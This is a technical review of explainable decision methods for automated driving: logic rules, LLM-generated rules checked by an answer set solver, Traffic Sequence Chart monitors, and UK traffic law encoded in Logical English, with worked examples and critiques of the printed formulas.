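Logic programmers have known about this weakness for a long time. Arias, Carro and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling and Reasoning in Event Calculus using Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming*, describe a bus at a railway crossing. One rule lets the bus cross if there is no evidence of a train, but evidence may be missing because the sensors are faulty. A stricter rule requires proof that no train is coming, for example from sensors that confirm the track is empty within a safe distance. This stricter "not" is called classical or strong negation, and s(CASP) supports it.

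With both kinds of "not", a program can also recognise when it doesn't know. In another railway example, from *On Strong and Default Negation in Logic Program Updates (Extended Version)* (2014), a person crosses only with evidence that the line is free, waits on evidence of a train, and listens when there is neither. A merging car could follow the same pattern:

- If the sensors confirm that the left lane is empty, merge.
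- If they detect a vehicle there, brake.
- If they establish neither, hold back and keep looking.

Autoware's planner already receives a grid that separates free space from hidden space, and a similar grid could supply the positive evidence. The proof would then include what the sensors confirmed, which an investigator could check. However, a car that requires positive evidence may wait a long time at a busy merge, and the stricter rule still fails if a sensor wrongly reports free space.

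### Correct rules and complete facts

Kothawade and colleagues claim that their system's decisions "will always be correct" if its model of driving and its inputs are correct. The engine does guarantee that its conclusions follow from the facts and rules it is given, which no one can promise for a neural network. The rest of the claim depends on what counts as correct. If correct rules are those that give the right manoeuvre in every situation, the claim is true by definition, and the difficult work of writing such rules remains to be done.

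The inputs also have to be complete. In the glare example, the merge could be unsafe even if every fact from perception were true, because one fact was missing. Saz, Xu and Fekri (2026), in *Goal-Oriented Logic-based Semantic Communication for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, produced this kind of failure in a driving simulator. Connected cars could send only a limited number of facts at a time to a roadside computer, which applied 152 traffic rules and sent back conclusions such as collision warnings. A language model in each car then chose the manoeuvre.

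None of the ten scenarios ended in a collision when the system chose the most relevant facts and conclusions to send, but all ten had at least one when it chose at random. The collisions in the results table add up to 22, though the paper's introduction gives 16. The rules were the same in both conditions. Saz and colleagues inspected the records and found that every collision resulted from missing safety information, while the cars acted consistently with what they had received. In a highway merge, for example, only one of the two cars received a warning. The comparison shows that good rules help little when the facts they need don't arrive, though random selection is a harsh test because it lost more than half of the relevant facts on the way to the roadside computer, and each condition had only one trial per scenario.

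Writing correct rules is also harder than one might expect from a catalogue of 35. *Spatial Intelligence of a Self-driving Car and Rule-Based Decision Making* (Kikot, 2023) describes the rules in the planner of Sber Automotive Technologies, which has about 300 automated vehicles. One rule makes the car ignore pedestrians whose positions overlap with an area under and around the car. Engineers shrank this area after the car wrongly ignored one pedestrian, then widened it at the sides after the car braked needlessly for another. Another rule adds 25 cm to the size of any obstacle more than 12 m away, so that the car slows down and has more time to identify it.

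Most of Sber's rules came from test drives in which the car had handled other road users badly. A proof that cites the extra 25 cm would be faithful, but it would mean little to a passenger who didn't know the rule's history. It would be more useful to engineers. Kikot writes that rules give them a language for discussing bugs, because they can ask which rule did or did not work as expected.

### Using rules to check perception

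Kothawade and colleagues proposed adding rules to catch some perception mistakes. In their example, a camera reads a 35 mph sign as 85. A rule can compare the reading with a reasonable speed for the surroundings and use the lower of the two. If programmers set 40 mph as reasonable for a city, the car will limit itself to 40, which is still too fast but far better than 85. The rule doesn't help when the reading is too low. If the camera reads a 65 mph highway sign as 35, the car will limit itself to 35.

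The AUTO-DISCERN paper also discusses a Tesla that failed to merge right. Its radar had detected a barrier on the left, but the camera software apparently mistook a reflection on the barrier for a lane marking. The paper's rule gives the car a reason to move right whenever a sensor measures something too close on the left, whatever the camera reports. The proof would then include evidence from outside the camera. But a false radar reading could now start an unnecessary lane change. And if the right lane counts as clear in the same way as the left lane did, the correction relies on another absence of evidence.

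Kimbrell and colleagues built a system for this kind of checking and left driving decisions to other software. Their rules use the behaviour of nearby traffic. If a group of cars is crossing the intersection ahead, the light facing the ego vehicle is probably red, even if the camera model missed it. If several cars change lanes at the same place and no intersection explains it, perception may have missed an obstacle.

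In eight simulated recordings, adding the rules raised the accuracy of red-light detection by 5 to 56 percentage points, though in the weakest case it reached only 41%. The rules also identified every blocked lane in four other recordings, but cars were always changing lane around the blockage, which is the clue the rule relies on. In the test with animals on the road, the vision model, which had not been trained on such animals, detected none of them, and the combined system found about 30%.

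The obstacle rule also uses negation as failure, since it applies only when there is no evidence of an intersection. If the software misses an intersection, the rule may infer an obstacle that isn't there. The likely result is unnecessary caution, which is much better than merging into an unseen car. However, the method relies on observing other traffic, so it would not help with a single overlooked motorcyclist on an otherwise empty road.

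### When a language model writes the rules

Hand-written rules cannot anticipate every scene. Wei and AbdAlmageed (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework Combining Inductive and Deductive Reasoning for Autonomous Driving Planning*, hand much of the writing to a language model. Their system, NS-Plan, makes a decision in four steps:

1. Perception turns the scene into facts, including each object's category, distance, speed and time to collision.
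2. A language model reads the facts and writes three to six rules for that frame. Each rule suggests one of nine actions and one of six target speeds, with a label for the type of reason.
3. A program checks the rules for contradictions and formatting errors, and sends any errors back to the model for another attempt.
4. Clingo, a widely used answer set solver, combines the rules with fixed safety rules and settles conflicts. Emergencies come first, then safety precautions, then compliance and efficiency.

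Suppose a pedestrian is crossing although the car has a green light. The model might write these two rules:

pedestrian_ahead ∧ distance < 15 m → suggestion(yield, zero, safety)

green_light → suggestion(keep_lane, normal, compliance)

Both apply, and the solver selects yielding because safety outranks compliance. An engineer can trace the decision to the pedestrian, the rule and the priority order.

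Clingo takes 2.46 ms per frame, but the language model takes about 1 second. In a driving simulator, Wei and AbdAlmageed therefore ran the model in the background and refreshed the rules every 1.5 seconds, while Clingo made ten decisions a second. If new rules failed the check, the system kept the old ones. At 50 km/h, a car covers 21 m in 1.5 seconds, so it may be applying rules the model wrote for a different part of the street.

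The driving results are mixed. On recorded scenes, NS-Plan's planned paths collided with other road users 0.07% of the time, compared with 0.09% for MomAD, the learned planner it builds on. On a harder set of scenes with turns, the rate fell from 0.32% to 0.07%. But within the first second of the plan, the collision rate on the full set rose from 0.01% to 0.03%. In the simulator, NS-Plan succeeded on about 22% of 220 routes and MomAD on 18%.

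Wei and AbdAlmageed also tested the parts separately. Adding the logic without their physical model of the car's motion gave a collision rate of 0.11%, slightly worse than MomAD's. Only the combination of the two improved on MomAD, with a rate of 0.08% in that test, so the logic alone doesn't account for the safer paths.

A proof from generated rules explains less than one from AUTO-DISCERN. It can show that the pedestrian rule led to the decision to yield, but not why that rule existed. The language model generated the rule moments earlier, through a process no easier to inspect than that of any other neural network. It also chose the label "safety", which set the rule's priority. The model could select a manoeuvre first and then generate a rule whose conditions fit the scene. The derivation would be valid, but the rule would be a rationalization. The automatic check finds malformed and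 contradictory rules, but it can miss a bad rule that is well formed and consistent.

People can read and debate AUTO-DISCERN's 35 rules before the car drives. *ADRD* (2025) uses a language model to generate driving rules as executable decision trees. Engineers can review these trees in the same way if they fix them in advance. Nobody can review rules beforehand if they appear and disappear within 1.5 seconds, but an investigator could read them afterwards in a complete log.

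Generated rules also complicate counterfactual tests. To check whether the car yielded because of a pedestrian, an engineer can delete the pedestrian from the facts and run the solver again with the same rules. The decision to yield will probably disappear. But in a real scene without the pedestrian, the model would have written other rules, and one of them might have made the car yield to a cyclist. To test the whole system, the engineer has to have the model write new rules for the changed scene, and may need to repeat the test many times if the model's output varies.

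Finally, a proof of the decision may not cover the path the car takes. NS-Plan converts the decision into numbers that influence a neural network, but the network can still adjust the path. *Commit2Drive* (2026) describes a stricter connection, in which the software considers only actions that match the decision and picks the one its network scores highest. The decision can come from a language model or from hand-written rules, without retraining. A proof that the car had to yield then limits it to paths that yield, but the network's scores still determine which of those it takes.

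## Traffic Sequence Charts: explanations shown before the manoeuvre

A reason code or a proof comes from the software that chose the manoeuvre, but a neural network that plans a path from camera images provides nothing similar. Grundt and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, therefore prepare explanations without looking inside the planner. Engineers draw traffic situations in advance and attach to each drawing the manoeuvres people should and shouldn't expect. On the road, a program keeps checking whether the current traffic matches a drawing. When it does, a display shows the attached manoeuvres, ideally before the car starts any of them.

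### The MAB-EX cycle

The link between situations and manoeuvres comes from an explanation model. Blumreiter, Greenyer and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Self-Explainable Cyber-Physical Systems*, defined this as a model of a system's behaviour that captures causal relationships between events and the system's reactions. They placed it in a cycle called MAB-EX, which they adapted from an IBM design for software that adjusts itself:

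1. Monitor: collect sensor data, the controller's commands and possibly the user's reactions.
2. Analyse: decide whether anything needs explaining, because someone asked or because the behaviour is unusual.
3. Build: search the explanation model for possible causes.
4. EXplain: put the result into a form that suits the recipient, such as a sentence for a driver or a log for an engineer.

In one example, a driver approaches roadworks on the opposite side of a narrow street. The road ahead looks free, but a controller at the obstacle does not let the car in. Two of the explanation model's rules apply, because another car, which the driver may not see yet, is already coming through and an emergency vehicle has registered to pass. The driver receives both reasons, whereas Autoware's crosswalk module may stop checking after it finds one.

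Blumreiter and colleagues note that such rules can exist only in the explanation software or can also serve as the controller's code. This choice largely determines how faithful the explanations are. They can hardly diverge from the controller if the same rules run it. Otherwise, somebody has to keep the rules in step with a controller that works in another way.

*Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde, 2026), a review of 105 studies, describes MAB-EX as largely conceptual, with only a partial prototype. Only 24 of the studies fitted the review's definition of a system that explains its own behaviour at runtime. The literature search ended in April 2025, before Grundt and colleagues published what they describe as the first concrete implementation of the MAB-EX cycle's runtime steps.

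### Extracting a model from a timed automaton

In *From Specification Models to Explanation Models*, Schwammberger and Klös (2022) proposed extracting the explanation model from a specification that engineers already have. Their example is a timed automaton, a diagram of states with clocks and conditions for moving from one state to the next. It controls a car turning at an intersection and has four states: far away, crossing ahead, manoeuvre pending and on crossing.

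As the car approaches, it broadcasts a priority number, which rises the longer a car waits. It returns to the "far away" state if its path conflicts with another car's, or if another car reports an equal or higher priority. Otherwise, after a fixed wait, it prepares to turn. It can still abort at this point if a vehicle arrives whose priority is higher by at least a set amount s. Writing p_E for the ego vehicle's priority and p_c for the other vehicle's, the rule is:

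p_c ≥ p_E + s → abort

The extraction treats each action in the diagram as something to explain and the conditions on it as the reasons. For example, searching backwards from "abort" finds the priority rule. Engineers then remove what the recipient doesn't need. For a passenger, Schwammberger and Klös remove the internal counters, the broadcasts and the preparation, which leaves only starting and aborting the turn. Finally, an expert adds ordinary words, so the abort rule now says that emergency vehicles have right of way. That wording is correct only if no ordinary car can reach such a high priority, which the engineers would have to check.

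Schwammberger and Klös had not yet implemented the process. It also depends on an automaton that correctly represents everything the system can do. Engineers might be able to build one for a crossing controller they wrote themselves, but a trained driving network doesn't come with one. Grundt and colleagues leave this problem open by assuming that experts have already created an explanation model. They begin by putting the model's situations into a form that a computer can check.

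### From a drawing to a formula

Traffic Sequence Charts are a visual language with an exact logical meaning. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen et al., 2025) traces them to a 2014 notation that helped systems engineers, traffic psychologists and safety engineers discuss highway situations. The charts date from 2017. A chart states what has to be true in a situation, not how to produce it step by step, so it is well suited to checking whether a real drive fits the description.

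Researchers originally wanted such checks for testing. Grundt, Köhne and colleagues (2022) outlined how to monitor whether driving software complies with requirements that draw on the knowledge of lawyers, safety experts and psychologists. Stemmer, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime Monitoring of Complex Scenario-based Requirements for Autonomous Driving Functions*, developed monitors for the sampled data that a real system provides. The explanation method reuses these monitors but uses a match to trigger a display, not to decide whether the car broke a rule.

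To draw a situation, an engineer needs a list of object types with their attributes, such as a car's position and speed, and a dictionary that assigns a symbol to each type. To show the ego vehicle closing in on a slower car, the engineer places its symbol on the canvas to the left of the other car's and draws a line between them that shows the permitted distance. A box around each car's symbol means that the car may be anywhere across the width of its lane. A crossed-out box over the left lane means that no car may be there.

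Algorithms help translate the drawing into a formula. In the formula below, x is the position along the road in metres and y the position across it. The right lane runs from the road's right edge, yR, to the middle line, yM. The formula that Grundt and colleagues print for this situation has five parts, all of which must hold:

- yR < ego.y < yM: the ego vehicle is in the right lane.
- yR < other.y < yM: so is the other car.
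- ego.x + 25 ≤ other.x: this is the distance condition.
- ego.v > other.v: the ego vehicle is faster.
- ego.inRange(left) = ∅: the list of cars detected in the left lane is empty.

The monitor inserts the latest values into the formula and returns true or false. One drawing covers every combination of positions and speeds that satisfies its formula, so a finite number of drawings can cover infinitely many concrete situations.

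The last part has the same weakness as AUTO-DISCERN's merge rule, because the list is empty when perception misses a car. The lane conditions also work best on a straight road. On a bend, both x and y change as a car follows its lane, so fixed limits on y no longer describe the lane. In *Abstract Scene Graphs*, Saxena, Westphal and Fränzle (2025) criticise the charts and similar languages for lacking a good way to represent curves. They propose a graph that directly records which lane a car is on, though their method for comparing graphs may be too slow to use while driving.

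### Four phases of an overtaking

Grundt and colleagues demonstrate the method with a car that catches up with a slower van on a two-lane carriageway, passes it and returns to the right lane. They divide this into four phases, each with its own drawing and manoeuvres:

| Phase | Situation, as the text describes it | Manoeuvres to expect | Manoeuvre not to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Approaching | Slower vehicle more than 25 m ahead, left lane free | Signal and move left, or slow down and stay behind | Overtaking on the right |
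| 2. Closing the gap | Slower vehicle at most 25 m ahead, left lane free | Signal and move left | Overtaking on the right |
| 3. Lane change | Signalling left and changing lane to overtake | Reach the left lane and start to pass | Slow down and drop back behind the vehicle |
| 4. Overtaking | In the left lane, about to pass the slower vehicle | Return to the right lane in front of it | Slow down and return behind it |

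The manoeuvres are charts too, each made of two drawings in sequence. The display puts each manoeuvre in a coloured frame: green if it is the only one expected, blue if it is one of several, and red if people should not expect it. In phase 2, a passenger would see a green frame showing the car moving left and a red frame showing it passing on the right, which German traffic law forbids.

Grundt and colleagues call a manoeuvre "expectable" if the explanation model allows the car to continue with it from the current situation. Calling it expectable is not a prediction based on what the planner is about to do.

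The frames also show the manoeuvres without the reasons for them. Beyer and colleagues require an explanation of behaviour to include at least one reason, so by their standard the display is closer to a forecast than to an explanation. The formula contains the conditions, so engineers could add a reason such as "slower vehicle 20 m ahead, left lane free". Grundt and colleagues mention text and sound as possible extensions.

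### The simulated test

Grundt and colleagues simulated the overtaking in the driving simulator CARLA. They wrote one monitor for each phase and supplied data on the two vehicles 20 times per second. The monitors detected each situation in under 1 ms, and each lasted more than 2 seconds, so the display could appear before the manoeuvre it described.

With 20 updates per second, a change on the road can take up to 50 ms to reach a monitor, so the 1 ms figure probably covers only the calculation. But at 100 km/h a car travels only about 1.4 m in 50 ms, which matters little for a situation that lasts 2 seconds. Grundt and colleagues ran the test on a workstation with 192 GB of memory and have yet to try the method on computers built for cars. Still, checking a few inequalities takes so little computation that speed is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

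The formula for phase 3 requires the left indicator to be on, so by the time it matches, the car has already signalled the lane change. Only messages in the earlier phases can announce the lane change before the indicator does. The phase 3 message still appears before the car reaches the left lane and passes the van.

The test shows that the monitors can follow a manoeuvre as it unfolds and select a picture in time. It covered only one overtaking manoeuvre in light traffic, and the simulator supplied sensor data without noise or missed objects. The test had no human participants, so it provides no evidence on whether such early messages help people or raise their trust.

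### The reversed inequality

The printed formulas for the first two phases do not match their descriptions. Phase 1 is supposed to apply when the van is more than 25 m ahead, but its distance condition, ego.x + 25 > other.x, is true when the gap is less than 25 m. Phase 2 is supposed to apply at 25 m or less, but its distance condition, ego.x + 25 ≤ other.x, is true when the gap is at least 25 m.

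Suppose the ego vehicle is at 100 m and the van at 120 m, so the gap is 20 m. Both are in the right lane, the ego vehicle is faster, and the left lane is empty. According to the text, this is phase 2. But 100 + 25 = 125, which is greater than 120, so the formula for phase 1 is true and the formula for phase 2 is false. The table shows this case and three others with the same speeds and lanes:

| Ego vehicle | Van | Phase according to the text | Phase according to the formulas |
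|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 120 m | 2 | 1 |
| 100 m | 140 m | 1 | 2 |
| 100 m | 125 m | 2 | 2 |
| 140 m | 120 m | none | 1 |

The text and the formulas agree only at a gap of exactly 25 m. At 20 m, the passenger would see both overtaking and staying behind the van as manoeuvres to expect, although the model's designers meant to announce only overtaking. At 40 m, the passenger would see only overtaking, although staying behind should still be an option.

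In the last row, the van is 20 m behind the ego vehicle. The formula for phase 1 does not require the van to be in front, so it becomes true again once the car has overtaken and returned to the right lane, provided the car is still faster than the van and the left lane is empty. The display would then show that the car may overtake a van it has just passed.

The simulator's monitors may have used the correct conditions, since the code need not match the printed formulas. But the example shows that an explanation model can be formally precise and still wrong. The monitor would evaluate the reversed formula without error, and anyone checking a log would find that every displayed message followed from its conditions.

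An automatic check for contradictions might not catch the two reversed formulas, because they exclude each other at every distance, just as the correct ones would. Grundt and colleagues suggest that a set of explanations for passengers should never produce two matches at once, and that engineers can verify this with a consistency analysis. Becker (2026) developed such a method in *A Consistency Analysis Method for Traffic Sequence Charts*. An engineer could find the error by entering 100 and 120 and comparing the result with the description.

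However, the check would find that phases 1 and 3 overlap, since both can match when the car has started to signal but is still in the right lane. The display would then show staying behind the van as expected and dropping back behind it as not expected.

Phase 3 has another problem, which a check for overlaps would not reveal. Its description assumes a free left lane, but the printed formula doesn't require one. If a fast car came up in the left lane, the monitor would still match the phase. The display would then mark abandoning the lane change as a manoeuvre not to expect, even though it might be the safest choice.

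Such slips are easy to make when people move between words, drawings and formulas. Müller, Osterloh and colleagues (2026) work on automating part of this translation in *Robust Translation of Natural Language into Traffic Sequence Charts*, because domain experts often describe traffic situations in words. An automatic translator can also make mistakes, so its output needs the same test with example positions.

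### What the model permits and what the planner computes

Correcting the formula would not remove the main objection to the method, which is that the display shows what the explanation model permits in a situation, not what the planner computed. Before the indicator comes on, the monitors use only the positions and speeds of the vehicles and the list of cars in the left lane. These inputs do not include the planner's intended path or the reason for it.

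Suppose a car with a learned planner is 20 m behind the van and the left lane is empty. The network has learned to stay behind vehicles near an exit because drivers in its training data often did so. With the corrected formulas, the display shows overtaking as the only manoeuvre to expect, but the car stays behind the van. The passenger therefore sees a message that is correct according to the model but doesn't match what the car does.

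The message can also announce the right manoeuvre but give the wrong reason. The car might move left because its route continues in the left lane, in which case it would have done so even on an empty road, without the slow van. A passenger who judges the display by whether the announced manoeuvre happens would not notice the error.

Grundt and colleagues reply that a complete formal model of the vehicle's behaviour is infeasible because traffic is too varied and changeable, and AI-based driving software is too opaque. They argue that people still need reliable explanations, and they define "expectable" as only what the model permits.

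This is a good argument for using an incomplete model, but it only partly answers the objection. A model can leave out most situations and still be accurate about the ones it includes. The overtaking model's accuracy depends on how the planner behaves 20 m behind a van, which engineers can investigate without a complete model.

The method would make such an investigation fairly easy, because both the situations and the manoeuvres have formulas. After each match, a monitor could check which of the listed manoeuvres the car then performed. Grundt and colleagues say that test engineers could use the charts to validate decisions, although their demonstration has monitors only for the four situations. If the car overtook in 95 of 100 matches for phase 2, the forecast would be fairly reliable. To find out whether the car overtook because of the van, engineers would still need a counterfactual test,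 such as removing the van in a simulator and running the planner again.

A car could also compare the planner's path with the listed manoeuvres before it displays anything. This would work even if people can't interpret the planner, since a neural network such as Autoware's Diffusion Planner still outputs a trajectory. If the path stays behind the van and the model lists only overtaking, the display could stay blank and the car could save the case for an engineer. This would prevent some false announcements, but it would not ensure that the stated reason is what led the planner to choose the path.

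### When no drawing matches

If every monitor returns false, the display has nothing to show. Grundt and colleagues treat this as a warning. The people who wrote the explanation model may not have considered the situation, or the model may include it but lack the matching explanation. A faulty sensor could also be the cause. The car could then record data or, if the situation seems unsafe, switch to a cautious fallback.

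An engineer has to compare the recording with the explanation model to tell these causes apart, because the monitors output the same "false" for each. The repair also depends on the cause. A missing explanation may need only one new drawing, while an unconsidered situation may mean that nobody knows how the car will behave in it.

With only four drawings, the warning would go off often. If the car slows to the van's speed and follows it, as phase 1 permits, no phase matches, because phases 1, 2 and 4 require the car to be faster and phase 3 requires the left indicator. No phase matches either if the car is catching up with the van while other traffic occupies the left lane. In both cases the display would be blank, though a passenger stuck behind the van might well want a reason.

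Engineers can fill such gaps by adding drawings as they find them. *Towards Runtime Detection of Novel Traffic Situations* (Saxena, Grundt and colleagues, 2025) applies this to data collection. A test car's sensors can produce about 5 GB of data per second, most of it from familiar situations, so in this method the car records only while no drawing in a catalogue matches the current situation. In a simulated example, the catalogue starts empty, so the car records everything. Experts then review the recordings and add three drawings of a two-lane highway, after which the car no longer treats those situations as new.

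Their catalogue contains another mismatch between words and formula. One drawing is supposed to place the ego vehicle in the right lane, but the printed formula uses the left lane's boundaries. With this formula, the car would keep recording the right-lane situation as new, even though the experts had added a drawing for it.

A growing catalogue reduces the number of blank displays, but engineers can't tell from it how much remains uncovered. Saxena and colleagues leave to future work the tools for arguing that a catalogue is complete. The warning also appears only when a situation fits no drawing, not when it fits the wrong one. If perception misses a motorcycle in the left lane, the monitor for an empty lane can match, and the passenger sees the car's next move in a green frame.

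## Traffic law as executable rules

The experts who write an explanation model for Traffic Sequence Charts have to decide for themselves which manoeuvres people should expect. For many situations, though, traffic law already has rules for what a driver must, may or must not do. If programmers turn those rules into code, software can check a manoeuvre against them and list the rules that made it lawful.

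In *A Legal Logic Programming Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, Sartor and Wyner (2025) write the UK Highway Code's rules on junctions in Logical English, a restricted form of English that software translates into Prolog, a logic programming language. People can then read the same text that the vehicle runs. In the Code, "MUST" marks a legal duty, and breaking it is an offence. "Should" marks advice, though courts may still use a failure to follow it as evidence. *Mind the Gaps* (Sartor, Wyner and Contissa, 2025) describes an earlier version of the system with the same aim. The paper argues that one code should apply to human and automated drivers, and that people should be able to question the car on the same grounds as a human driver.

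### Rule 171, from the Code to a verdict

The system has separate programs for the vehicle, the detectors and the validator. In the design, a learned component proposes an action and a logic component checks it against the rules. A detector represents a roadside camera, which records what the car does but has no access to its reasons. The validator represents a police officer or judge.

Under Rule 171, a driver who reaches a junction marked with a stop sign and a solid white line must stop before crossing that line. Suppose a car drives through such a junction without stopping. The rule then passes through these stages:

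1. In Logical English, the rule begins "a vehicle must stop behind the line at a junction" and lists three conditions. The vehicle is at the junction, it sees a stop sign, and it sees a solid white line across the road.
2. The translator turns each condition into Prolog. For example, "the vehicle sees stop sign" becomes sees(A, 'stop sign'), where A can be any vehicle.
3. The car's sensors supply the three facts, and the car asks whether it may enter the junction. The rule says that it must stop first. The car logs the facts, the question and the answer.
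4. The car drives on anyway. A detector registers this as a potential violation.
5. The validator receives the detector's report, along with the car's facts and reasoning. It applies the same traffic rules. If they permitted the action, the violation is "mitigated". Otherwise it is "punishable".

For an ordinary car, the verdict is "punishable". In plain English, the explanation would be roughly, "The car had to stop because it was at the junction and detected a stop sign and a solid white line, and no exception applied." Sartor and colleagues list a fine of £100 and three penalty points for a driver who ignores a traffic sign.

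The last two stages come from the earlier version, which Sartor and colleagues demonstrated with vehicles crossing a red light. It classified the crossing as a punishable violation for an ordinary car and a mitigated violation for an ambulance. Sartor and Wyner were still moving these stages into the new system. They have run vehicles in simulation but have not yet extracted measurements, so nobody knows how often the verdicts would be right.

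### What the translation loses

The printed code for Rule 171 covers only the rule's first sentence. The second tells drivers to wait for a safe gap before they move off. A car that stops at the line and then pulls out in front of a cyclist would satisfy the code.

The regulations behind the rule are stricter. *The significance of particular signs in Schedule 9* prohibits a vehicle from crossing the line in a way that is likely to endanger anyone, and requires it to stop before entering the major road if the line is not clearly visible. The encoded rule applies only if the car detects the line. If snow covers the line, the law still requires the car to stop, but the code does not, and a validator with the same rule would not flag a failure to stop.

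The printed version of Rule 170 also omits the condition that the driver is turning. In the Code's *Using the road (159 to 203)*, the rule advises drivers to give way to pedestrians who are crossing, or waiting to cross, a road the driver is turning into or out of. Without that condition, the rule would advise a car going straight on to give way to someone waiting to cross the side road.

Programmers could correct these early examples, but a reader might miss the omissions because the Logical English looks so much like the original. Testing can help. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) applied a set of rules for German dual carriageways to recorded traffic and exposed errors in the definitions of the conditions. Researchers who encoded Queensland's overtaking rules asked domain experts to interpret simulated scenarios, as Collenette, Dennis and Fisher recount in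 *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022).

### Crossing a solid line

Drivers in Britain may not cross double white lines in the middle of the road if the line nearer to them is solid. Rule 129, in *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*, lets them cross to pass a stationary vehicle, such as a broken-down van that fills the lane, if this is necessary and the road is clear. The same exception covers overtaking a cycle, a horse or a road maintenance vehicle travelling at 10 mph or less.

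A programmer might first write two separate rules:

solid_line → must_not_cross

stationary_vehicle_ahead ∧ necessary ∧ road_clear → may_cross

Both apply to the van, so the program concludes that the car may cross and must not cross. In classical logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, which would make the rules useless. A default rule avoids this:

solid_line ∧ not exception → must_not_cross

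stationary_vehicle_ahead ∧ necessary ∧ road_clear → exception

With a similar rule for slow cycles, horses and maintenance vehicles, the program can decide the following cases, assuming that the car has to cross the line to get past:

| Ahead of the car | Rest of the road | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Broken-down van | Clear | May cross |
| Broken-down van | Oncoming car | Must not cross |
| Cyclist at 8 mph | Clear | May cross |
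| Cyclist at 12 mph | Clear | Must not cross |
| Farm tractor at 8 mph | Clear | Must not cross, because the exception doesn't list tractors |

As with AUTO-DISCERN's merge rule, road_clear needs positive evidence, or an oncoming car that perception has missed will make an illegal crossing look legal.

Separate rules also need priorities. Rule 165 forbids overtaking across a solid line but refers the reader to Rule 129, so Rule 129 prevails when its exception applies. If a programmer encoded Rule 165 without that reference, the car would stay behind the slow cyclist. Rule 163 advises leaving at least 1.5 m of space when overtaking a cyclist at up to 30 mph. On a narrow road, the car may have to cross the line to leave that much space. If the cyclist is doing 12 mph, Rule 129 forbids crossing it, and the car has to wait.

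Manas and Paschke (2023), in *Legal Compliance Checking of Autonomous Driving with Formalized Traffic Rule Exceptions*, add an exception to the German rule on red lights. They use temporal logic, in which a formula can require something to hold at all times. Their basic rule requires a car at an intersection with a red light to stop before the line. The revised rule accepts either of two outcomes:

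- the car stops before the line, or
- a priority vehicle, such as an ambulance, is behind the car and the car crosses the line.

A car that moves forward to let the ambulance through complies with the revised formula. So does a car that stays where it is and blocks the ambulance, because stopping still satisfies the first option. To require the car to make way, the programmers would have to give that duty priority over the red light and add a condition that crossing the line is safe.

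### When the car supplies its own exception

Manas and Paschke distinguish an exception, where a rule does not apply or another rule overrides it, from a violation, where the vehicle breaks the rule. An explanation of an exception describes how the law applies ("the rule did not apply because the van was stationary"), whereas an explanation of a violation gives the reason for breaking the rule ("the car broke the rule to save time").

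Sartor and Wyner's printed code doesn't distinguish a car's motive for a manoeuvre from a justification for it. Since nobody can list every abnormal situation in advance, they let the car add an exception while it is driving. Each car can have a high-level goal, such as taking a patient to hospital, which they call a "justification" although it doesn't establish that the manoeuvre was permissible. In the printed rule, any such goal creates an exception to the duty to stop, so being late would excuse the car as well as a medical emergency would. The validator is supposed to judge the reason afterwards, but if it used this rule unchanged, it would accept every reason the car gave.

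Another piece of code lets a car break a rule if it has enough tokens to cover the penalty, much like a driver with points left on a licence. The penalty is then deducted from the car's tokens, and its risk level, meaning how much risk it will accept, falls by the same proportion. With 12 tokens, a penalty of 3 and a risk level of 0.4, the car would end up with 9 tokens and a risk level of 0.3. The car must still follow the rules if it detects someone it might hit.

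A faithful explanation of why this car ran the stop sign would have to include its hurry, the apparently empty junction and its token balance, but the verdict "punishable" does not depend on any of them.

### How "endangered" becomes a distance

Exceptions to traffic rules have written conditions, but many rules also depend on words that no sensor can measure. German law, for example, forbids a driver who moves left to overtake from endangering anyone following in that lane. *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL* (Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues, 2017) turned this rule into a check on recorded positions and speeds.

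The team first wrote the rule with the vague term still in place: at all times, if the car is beginning to overtake, it must keep a safe distance from the vehicle behind. To define "safe distance", the team's legal scholars consulted court rulings and commentaries. These allow an overtaking car to make the follower slow down, provided the follower can do so safely. They set no fixed distance, but require that the follower be able to stop in time if the car in front brakes in an emergency.

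Physics supplies the rest. Let v be speed, b the hardest possible braking and δ the follower's reaction time, with F for the follower and L for the leading car, which is the one overtaking. If the leading car can brake at least as hard as the follower, the gap has to be larger than:

d = v_F δ + v_F² / (2b_F) − v_L² / (2b_L)

The first term is the distance the follower covers before it starts to brake. The others are the two cars' braking distances.

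In their simulated example, Rizaldi and colleagues set the reaction time to 1 second and the braking to 8 m/s² for every vehicle. Suppose both cars are travelling at 60 km/h (16.7 m/s) and are 20 m apart when the lane change begins. The table keeps the leading car's braking at 8 m/s² and changes the assumptions about the follower:

| Reaction time | Follower's braking | Distance needed | Does a 20 m gap endanger the follower? |
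|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 8 m/s² | 16.7 m | No |
| 2 s | 8 m/s² | 33.4 m | Yes |
| 1 s | 6 m/s² | 22.5 m | Yes |

The cars move identically in all three rows, so the verdict depends only on assumptions about the following driver's reaction time and braking. The differences are larger on a motorway. If the follower is travelling at 130 km/h and the overtaking car at 100 km/h, the original values require a gap of about 69 m. If a wet road limits both cars to braking at 4 m/s², the required gap is about 103 m.

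Lawmakers chose the word "endangered", courts and commentators narrowed its meaning, and the researchers chose the formula and example values. A manufacturer would have to choose its own values, and it has an interest in optimistic ones because a shorter safe distance makes more of its lane changes count as lawful. A regulator or court should therefore be able to see these values next to the verdict.

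Rizaldi and colleagues used Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that their distance test is correct for this model of braking. The proof rules out mistakes in the algebra, but it can't show that 1 second is a fair reaction time for the driver behind.

The law also requires the overtaking driver to return to the right lane "as soon as possible". Rizaldi and colleagues formalised this as returning exactly when there is enough room. Their simulated car failed this rule but passed after they weakened it to require only that there is enough room whenever the car returns. The weaker rule doesn't require the car to return as soon as possible, so a car could obey it and stay in the left lane indefinitely.

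The original formula was probably too strict for any car to satisfy. It counts a car as "merging" only at the moment the return begins, but there is usually still room to return after that moment. Rizaldi and colleagues mention another logic that could allow the car a certain time to return, though someone would then have to decide how many seconds count as "as soon as possible".

### FORVIA HELLA and RDFox

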